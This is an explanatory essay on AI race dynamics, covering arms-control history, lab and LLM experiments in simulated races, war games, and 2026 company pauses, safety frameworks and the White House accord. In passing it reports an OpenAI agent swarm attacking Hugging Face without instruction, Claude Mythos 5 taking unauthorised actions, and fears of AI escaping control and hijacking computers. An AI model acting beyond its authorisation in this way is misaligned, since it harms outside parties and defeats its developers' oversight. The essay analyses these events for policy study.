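History may make restraint look easier than it is if states mostly limit weapons they do not want very much. Suppose rivals consider limits on 100 useful weapons and 100 nearly useless ones, and agree to limit 5 of the useful weapons and 40 of the useless ones. Restraint would then succeed for 22.5% of all the weapons, but for only 5% of the useful ones. The National Institute for Public Policy takes roughly this view, and doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals.

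Several of the cases fit this pattern. The United States renounced biological weapons because it thought it could do without them, and it shut its only missile defence site in 1976, within months of completing it. But it refused to give up the hydrogen bomb, the most powerful of the five weapons.

Battleships are the best evidence that states will sometimes give up weapons they value. They look obsolete now, but in 1922 most admirals still expected them to decide a war in the Pacific, and many thought the Washington Naval Treaty endangered their countries. The great powers signed it anyway because the ships were ruinously expensive.

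The same powers failed to limit aircraft and armies, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to inspection problems. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so governments could not verify a limit without looking closely at each other's industry. Britain refused to allow this because inspectors would see how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain could defend it against Germany.

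The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can sometimes agree to give up useful weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles that both had recently been deploying. Earlier talks had failed over an American demand to inspect any site at any time, which the United States eventually realised it could not accept on its own territory either. According to Coe and Vaynman, the later talks succeeded partly because American engineers designed a sensor for the gate of a Soviet missile factory. The sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of the permitted ones.

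The record also understates restraint. If every state quietly decides not to build a weapon, there is no treaty to count. Restraint can also make a weapon look less useful than it would have become, because nobody spends decades improving it. The Soviet Union did keep improving biological weapons, and evidently thought they were worth the money.

The selection problem therefore involves visibility as well as usefulness. States have mostly limited weapons that they could watch from a distance, and when they could do so, they sometimes limited valuable ones. Governments consider AI extremely useful and can only partly observe it, and both are reasons to expect less success in limiting it than the list of past treaties suggests.

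### How AI compares

Like a battleship, a large AI data centre is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide, but it also has obvious civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar importance because warships are large and nobody could mistake them for civilian objects. AI's civilian uses make it more like the aircraft of the 1920s, which governments failed to limit.

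A cap on computing power would also go out of date much faster than a cap on tonnage. The Washington treaty scheduled a conference after about eight years to consider new technology. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues report, the computation needed for an AI model of a given ability would fall by a factor of about 6,600 in that time.

The hydrogen bomb is the closest parallel to AI in the fear of coming second. But Fermi and Rabi could rely on a test explosion to reveal that a rival was developing the bomb, while a company or state can train and test an AI model without producing anything so easy to detect. The committee also knew of no non-military use for the bomb, so renouncing it would not have hurt the economy.

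A pause in AI training would resemble the test moratorium if laboratories kept their staff and continued their research. A side that secretly prepared to resume would gain a head start, and its rivals would need to stay ready to restart to limit it.

A small civilian laboratory can hide forbidden AI research, just as it can hide forbidden work on biological weapons. The United States could safely fall behind in biological weapons, but a nuclear power could safely fall behind in AI only if Fearon is right that AI will not overcome its nuclear forces.

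The ABM Treaty is a more hopeful precedent, because two hostile powers monitored each other by satellite for thirty years. But each superpower could cheaply defeat the other's defences by adding missiles, and nobody has shown that a state could defeat a superintelligence as cheaply.

Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s could have solved their dual-use problem by banning all motor vehicles, so that nobody would have needed to tell military ones from civilian ones. The cost to their economies made this absurd. The AI treaty that Scher and colleagues propose follows the same logic by limiting every large training run, whatever its purpose. It would be easier to verify than a ban on military AI alone, but governments would have to give up much of what they want from the technology.

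## What do people and AI models do in simulated races?

People in simulated races tend to copy what their rival has just done, and they respond surprisingly little to how dangerous racing is. AI models playing the same game range from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, and one sentence in their instructions can move them from one extreme toward the other. Researchers can repeat a simulated race hundreds of times, unlike a real one, but the main experiment so far leaves out disasters that would harm all the racers.

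### Repeated dilemmas in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory of repeated games by paying people to play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner. A random draw after each round determines whether the game continues, and the chance of another round serves as the discount factor. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared such games with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of future rounds made people exploit each other significantly less, roughly as the theory predicts.

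*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many of these experiments. Players cooperated more often when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but in many of those cases most players still didn't cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating made sense even for a player who was quite unsure what the partner would do.

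In the worked example with a 20% risk of disaster, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium at a discount factor of 0.55. But if a company thinks its rival will either follow a grim trigger or race every year, then at a discount factor of 0.6 it needs to be 83% sure of the grim trigger before restraint is worthwhile. The required confidence falls to 43% at a discount factor of 0.75 and 15% at 0.9. The experiments suggest that restraint would be common when the required confidence is near 15% and rare when it is near 83%.

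In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as people gained experience. Companies building a dangerous technology may get only one race, so they might cooperate more than experienced players, or just behave more erratically.

### A race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people act as companies in a technology race. In each round, both players simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice adds 1 step of progress and an unsafe one adds 1.5. Each player earns 1 unit if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6.

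The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player who has made the most progress wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize. A winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who played unsafe in three of nine rounds faces a 20% risk.

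Mutual safety earns more than mutual racing only when the maximum risk is above about 13%, so the 10% version is not really a dilemma. Two players who always race can expect 61 units each at the 10% maximum, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. But a small edge is very valuable in all three versions. In a nine-round race against a player who always plays safe, one unsafe choice wins the whole prize at a ninth of the maximum risk. Even at the 90% maximum, that choice raises expected earnings from 59 to 99 units.

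Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. From the second round onward, players chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time at the 10% maximum, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. Players' appetite for gambles, tested before the race, didn't predict unsafe play.

The higher rate at 10% is weak evidence that danger affects how people play. Domingos and Han added that version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the version with a 60% maximum. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence of paired players on each other.

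A rival's last move was a better predictor of what a player would do next. In Domingos and Han's main analysis, if a player has just played safe, is level with the rival and has a 50% chance of playing unsafe next, an unsafe move by the rival raises that chance to about 65%. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs playing unsafe more often than others overall, the chance rises only to about 57%, and the effect falls just short of statistical significance. The smaller figure may understate the effect, because the researchers paired people at random and a pair's overall level of unsafe play probably came partly from the players copying each other.

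The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players played safe, those who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were behind were, if anything, less likely to do so again. Unsafe players also tend to get ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of players' positions from their habits.

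### A disaster that strikes only the winner

The risk in this game is private because a setback wipes out the winner's earnings but not the rival's. A player who holds back is therefore safe from the other's recklessness. If the disaster were shared, so that either player's setback wiped out both players' earnings, even the version with a 10% maximum risk would be a dilemma. Two players who always raced could expect 55 units each in that version, 11 at a 60% maximum and less than 1 at 90%.

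The rule also gives players who are sure to lose a reason to play unsafe, because they earn the higher round payments and only a winner can suffer a setback. If people who fall behind do race more, some may have noticed this. In a real AI race, a setback could also hurt those who are behind.

If a disaster would hit both racers, people might hold back to avoid harming a stranger, or they might decide that their own caution is pointless once the rival has started racing. Domingos and Han's results can't show which response would be more common.

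### The same race between AI models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, with each model playing both companies. Most of the seven are small, inexpensive models rather than their developers' most capable ones. The table compares five of them with people, and the figures for people leave out the first round.

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
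|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Each model's figures come from only ten races, but the differences between models are far too large to be luck. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, played unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds, respectively. Opus played unsafe almost every time at the 10% maximum and almost never at 90%, and its average suggests it also played safe at 60%. That is close to what two players would agree on if they could, since 10% is the only maximum at which both do slightly better by racing than by playing safe.

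In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, players act unsafely about 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. Neither people nor AI models behaved this way. People barely responded to the risk, and Opus seems to have switched to safety at a much lower risk than the evolutionary model implies.

Players with similar averages can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano's rates are close to people's, but a rival's last move carried only 7% of the weight in a statistical model predicting its choices, compared with 48% for people. Pham and colleagues also sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into just two. Companies that all took advice from the same AI model might therefore act much more alike than companies run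 by different people.

The models were also easy to steer. Pham and colleagues told some of them that the company's executive was very cautious, very risk-seeking, or somewhere in between. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's rate of unsafe play in this game is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave in a real company, where its instructions would be different.

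The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17%. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with single letters and changed the story around the game, its rate of unsafe play shifted by up to 34 percentage points. More capable models may do better, but the researchers don't report the same test for the seven models they compare with people.

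### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues extended the race to three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. In each round, the companies divide 4 units in proportion to their speed, and each company that plays safe loses 1 unit. With two companies, these rules give the same payoffs as before.

| Share of unsafe choices | Companies | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
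| **GPT-5-nano** | 3 | 17% | 18% | 13% |
| | 4 | 21% | 30% | 29% |
| | 5 | 20% | 21% | 24% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 3 | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| | 4 | 88% | 89% | 84% |
| | 5 | 80% | 87% | 85% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of competitors grew. GPT-5.4-nano was far less safe in the three-company races than in the two-player races, where it averaged about 55%, but Pham and colleagues didn't run the two sets of races under matched conditions.

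Adding companies also changes the incentives in this game. With five, a safe company loses money in every round whatever the others do. If all five always play safe, each gets a fifth of the prize, so a company would gain 80 units by taking one unsafe step, compared with 50 against a single rival. These races therefore can't show whether the number of competitors matters in itself, and they don't settle whether Polborn's model or the others are right.

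GPT-5-nano's results also show that a company's position in the race can be a misleading explanation for how safely it plays. With no description of the executive, the model played unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With a risk-loving executive, the reverse held, and it played unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because companies that often play unsafe end up in the lead, not because leading makes them reckless.

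### War games

In a policy war game, people who often know the subject play governments or companies and explain their choices. Players of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that academics have run since 2019, play the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025). They report that races were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), companies in the game tended to race and to give safety a lower priority, and governments that fell behind sometimes used force.

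That pattern fits the models of racing, but it comes from facilitators' memories of a game whose designers were already worried about races. The designers also chose which technologies the players could develop and how dangerous these would be.

RAND's exercises focus on how governments might react to a rival's AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants advised a simulated US national security adviser during a crisis over AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage urged a more aggressive response. This supports the view that beliefs about the advantage of being first drive racing, although people who already favoured a tough approach may also have been more inclined to believe in that advantage.

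According to *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), RAND designed its newer game, Breakwater, to study when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how beliefs about AI timelines affect the willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more stable. The dispute over MAIM depends on these questions. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so Breakwater is not yet a test of whether threats of sabotage would deter anyone.

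AI players make it easier to repeat a war game, but the results can depend heavily on the set-up. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, both played by AI. They avoided war in the first version, and again after the designers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations with a different design. The War on the Rocks team ran each version only a few times and can't tell which difference between the designs mattered.

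### Small stakes and few runs

We can't conclude from Domingos and Han's experiment that real companies would cut corners 56% of the time. The players could earn a bonus of at most £5, were anonymous, couldn't talk to each other and knew the exact risk. The head of an AI company has far more to lose, can call a rival, answers to investors and regulators, and has to guess how dangerous the next model is.

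Experiments are better at showing whether changing one rule changes what people do. Domingos and Han propose adding transparency, monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to their simulated race. If players who could inspect each other's work chose safety much more often than those who couldn't, this would be some evidence that verification builds trust, even with only £5 at stake. The effect might still be weaker among governments that feared conquest.

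War games draw on more of what real decision-makers know. Another War on the Rocks article argues that much of their value lies in showing how and why players reach a decision, especially when a game is run only once or twice. For example, a player might misread a defensive measure as preparation for an attack, revealing a danger that planners had missed. But a few games provide little evidence of how likely a real attack is, both because the players know that nobody can die and because the sample is so small. If a team ran ten games and saw no attack, the true rate in such games could still be as high as 26%.

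## Have AI companies and governments kept their promises of restraint?

AI companies seem to have carried out the short pauses they announced in 2026, but each could end its pause at any time. They had also loosened their most demanding promises before keeping them became expensive. Governments have promised very little. As of 5 December 2026, no American law required a frontier developer to slow down, and the first deadlines in the companies' agreement with the White House were still weeks away.

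### Promises with an exit

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take before training or releasing more capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs strong safeguards before release. A "Critical" model, which could create an entirely new kind of threat, also needs them during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

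OpenAI can relax these requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival did. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay "more protective than the other AI developer".

Staying more protective than the rival would do little on its own to limit the overall risk. In the example of a careful developer with a 10% risk of disaster and a rival with a 20% risk, the careful developer could let its own risk rise to 19% and still be the safer of the two, but the overall risk would rise from 28% to 35%. The condition about overall risk therefore matters more, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

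Anthropic's policy has moved in the same direction. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. A 2024 revision let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it had a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained", but it need not keep waiting once its lead is gone. That promise can delay the frontier by no more than the length of Anthropic's lead, so it would have required almost no delay in October, when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were tied.

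In June 2026 Anthropic also pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is probably right while the pledge stands alone, but the pledge could still matter if a law later made the others slow down.

These frameworks are not very credible promises. Employees would usually see a breach first, and outsiders might wait months for a leak. Until recently, the only penalty was a damaged reputation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, so California can enforce only the current promise. The fines are also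 small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and the maximum fine per violation is about 0.001% of that.

One argument for loose promises is that legislators can more easily require a precaution once many companies have adopted it voluntarily. This has happened to some extent in California, which made publishing a framework compulsory after most of the leading companies had already done it. But legislators who copy industry practice could also copy the clauses that let companies back out.

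### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a swarm of AI agents when they attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, without being told to. On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, which asked the US government to help make a joint slowdown possible.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability under its framework in Astra, an upcoming model. On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released the model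 two days later, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

OpenAI seems to have kept to the wording of its framework, which allows the company to release a Critical model once the safeguards are good enough. But the 2025 framework did not specify those safeguards. OpenAI wrote the standard, tested the model and decided it had passed, all within 27 days of the first warning. An internal advisory group makes recommendations on such decisions, but the company's leaders can reject them.

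Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work.

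Anthropic disclosed this pause only after it had begun, so rivals had no promise to rely on and less chance to pause in response. The pause is better evidence that a company will stop to fix a newly discovered problem than that it will hold back when nothing has gone wrong.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 11 September 2026) describes a staff meeting at which Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI also stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. Outsiders might struggle to tell how much of a company's slowdown comes from caution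 and how much from a shortage of computing power.

Anthropic may have made that year's biggest sacrifice for restraint earlier, when it held Claude Mythos back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding back a release delays revenue and keeps the model away from most people who might misuse it. But the developer can still use the model in its own research, so the delay slows that research less than it slows customers.

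### What the chief executives endorsed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

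Amodei proposed three steps but promised only the first, which was to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI. The third was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Hassabis and Musk also supported the idea. None of the endorsements included a speed or a date, so no rival could show that any of them had broken his word. Altman made a more specific promise the same day, pledging that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access.

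On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside groups that study or test AI models. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and the researchers who built the models. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

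Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments to the White House and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company delivering less than its chief executive promised, although the agreements cover only a first phase and OpenAI could widen access later.

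Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Tech Trenches reports that METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. This finding, which outsiders would not otherwise have known, supports Amodei's first reason for slowing down. However, Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative.

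The companies kept releasing models throughout this period. The dates below for Anthropic's models come from Tech Trenches, and the dates for Google's models come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| 2026 | Steps toward restraint | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| **28 July** | Employees' statement | |
| **18 August** | OpenAI announces its training pause | |
| **3 September** | | GPT-6 Astra |
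| **12 September** | Amodei's first essay | |
| **22 September** | | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| **29 September** | White House accord | |
| **Mid-October to 18 November** | | Four Gemini 4 models |
| **9 November** | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| **30 November** | Anthropic's training delay, OpenAI's proposal | |
| **3 December** | Compliance dates for the accord | |

None of these releases broke a promise. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and a company can pace its research while selling the models it has finished. But rivals can observe little about whether a company is keeping a promise that allows it to release a new frontier model ten days later. Google's releases are especially hard to interpret because Hassabis had endorsed pacing, and the same month a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, said the company was seeing early signs of AI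 improving itself.

### Would a joint pause be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. An antitrust suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, followed Amodei's September essay within a week.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, but a company can legally slow down on its own, even if it hopes its rivals will copy it. Courts do not treat similar behaviour alone as proof of an agreement, so separate announcements carry less legal risk than a shared schedule. Private talks about a joint pause add to the risk, because a plaintiff could use them as evidence that the companies had agreed.

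A court could see an agreement to delay new models as an agreement to limit output, since customers would wait longer for better products. Courts usually condemn such agreements between competitors without weighing their benefits. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

Companies cannot rely on the danger of competition as a defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could make an exception. AI companies that defended a joint pause by arguing that their race was dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

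Shared safety standards have a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge, because courts normally weigh their benefits against their harm to competition. An agreement to run a particular test before release would probably be legally safer than an agreement on a release date, even if both caused the same delay. A standard would be harder to defend if it mainly kept new competitors out.

The companies can also ask Congress together for a law that slows all of them, since antitrust law protects joint lobbying. A waiting period set by law would apply to each company without any agreement between them. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that follow a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government can also gain a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Informal approval from officials is not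 enough, because the Supreme Court decided in 1940 that oil companies could not justify fixing prices by pointing to federal encouragement.

Antitrust law also removes a common way of making promises credible, which is to sign a contract and sue if the other company breaks it. No court will enforce an illegal agreement, so a joint pause without government support would depend on each company's self-interest, and each could be sued for keeping its word.

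### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

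The one-page accord has four layers. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards. None of these layers limits how fast a company develops AI or how capable its models become. A company could comply fully and still race, though it would be harder to do so by skipping safety checks.

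The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

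The accord's deadlines make compliance much easier to check. If a company has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day, the White House and the other signatories can find out within days, faster than anyone could detect a breach of most safety frameworks. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. Each company chooses its own, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

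### The announcements of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if necessary. The company also paused some general releases until it gets better at detecting misuse.

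The second measure is an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend.

If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep its best model out of capability research about 8% of the time, and a 90-day wait about 49%. Either rule would slow research less than those figures suggest, because researchers can keep using the previous model. A wait slows research most when each new model is far better at research than the last, which is also when Amodei thinks people most need time to study the new one.

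The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for a federal law. Companies would also assess risks before each major training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block a release that was too dangerous. The other two principles are embedded evaluators and pacing.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It did not propose a number, a date or an enforcer, and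 Altman called the plan "a high-level idea".

OpenAI did take one new step by publishing how its models' perplexity had improved over time. It complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Publishing progress may reassure rivals who fear a secret lead. But if it shows them that the race is close, they may cut more corners, as they do in the race models where more information raises the risk.

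The table applies the four questions about a promise to the main steps and proposals of 2026.

| | Status on 5 December | Who could see a breach, and how soon? | What would it cost, and who would impose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's September pause** | Done | Employees, at once | Nothing, since OpenAI had set no minimum length |
| **Anthropic's training delay** | Under way | Employees at once, evaluators soon after | Bad publicity, or legal action by investors if Anthropic misled them |
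| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Promised, as an experiment | Employees, or evaluators who check the records | Bad publicity |
| **Auditors under the accord** | Promised by 31 December | The White House, within days | Whatever Trump decides |
| **A 60-to-90-day wait for everyone** | Proposed | A government agency with access to the companies | Penalties that Congress would have to write |
| **Limits on superintelligence** | Proposed | Nobody, until somebody sets a number | Nothing yet |

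Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November gave it slightly more reason to be honest about its delay, because a public company that lies to investors risks a lawsuit. But it could still legally end the delay at any time if it said so honestly, and shareholders may press it to. Its prospectus warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

### The United States and China

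The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI, and none of it limits how fast either can develop the technology. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this promise, but it may still be credible because each has its own reasons not to let AI start a nuclear war.

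In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the plan. A hotline could help if an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in both countries, since each government might otherwise blame the other. It would not require either side to slow down, and either government could hide an embarrassing incident without the other finding out.

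A hotline is still a sensible first step, because a country gives up almost nothing by setting one up and can learn from how the other side uses it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in June 1963, two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Both agreements came from a wish to avoid another crisis like the one over Cuba, but the hotline did not cause the treaty, which the two governments had been negotiating for years.

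Public statements on both sides were much more hostile. Trump had already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. At the signing of the accord, he said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. A government that believes this has a very high trust threshold, and Chinese officials who heard him had reason to doubt that the United States would ever hold back. China's state-run Global Times had dismissed Amodei's first essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

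Amodei's support for tighter chip controls makes this suspicion understandable. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and supports three chip-control bills that Amodei backs. The controls would lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for a pause, but they would also give China less reason to believe that American restraint was meant to benefit China too.

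In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* suggested starting with technical matters. It called for common measurements and incident-reporting rules, with the United States taking the lead. Two governments could use the same measurements without trusting each other much, and they would need something similar before agreeing on a limit.

### Can anyone outside check the delay?

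Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The delay was also partly known already, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors.

The prospectus is some of the best evidence that the delay is real because, as Tech Trenches accepts, a false statement in it could bring legal penalties. Embedded evaluators could confirm the rest by checking the planned date, reporting when training starts, and examining the records for the 14-day rule. But Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not commit anyone to these checks, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety work.

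Even a delay that everyone believed in might be a weak signal. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Lifland estimates that it sets back AI progress by only two or three days. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the day the essay was published. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise, but nothing in the price suggests that investors thought the delay would seriously hurt the company.

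In the top comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter replies that Anthropic is making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers.

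Moving the researchers is a better signal of restraint than securing the computers. A company that planned to race would still want secure computers to stop rivals from stealing its models, but it would be reluctant to give up the people who make those models more capable. The signal would be stronger if evaluators reported how many researchers had moved and whether they stayed.

### Do the rules favour incumbents?

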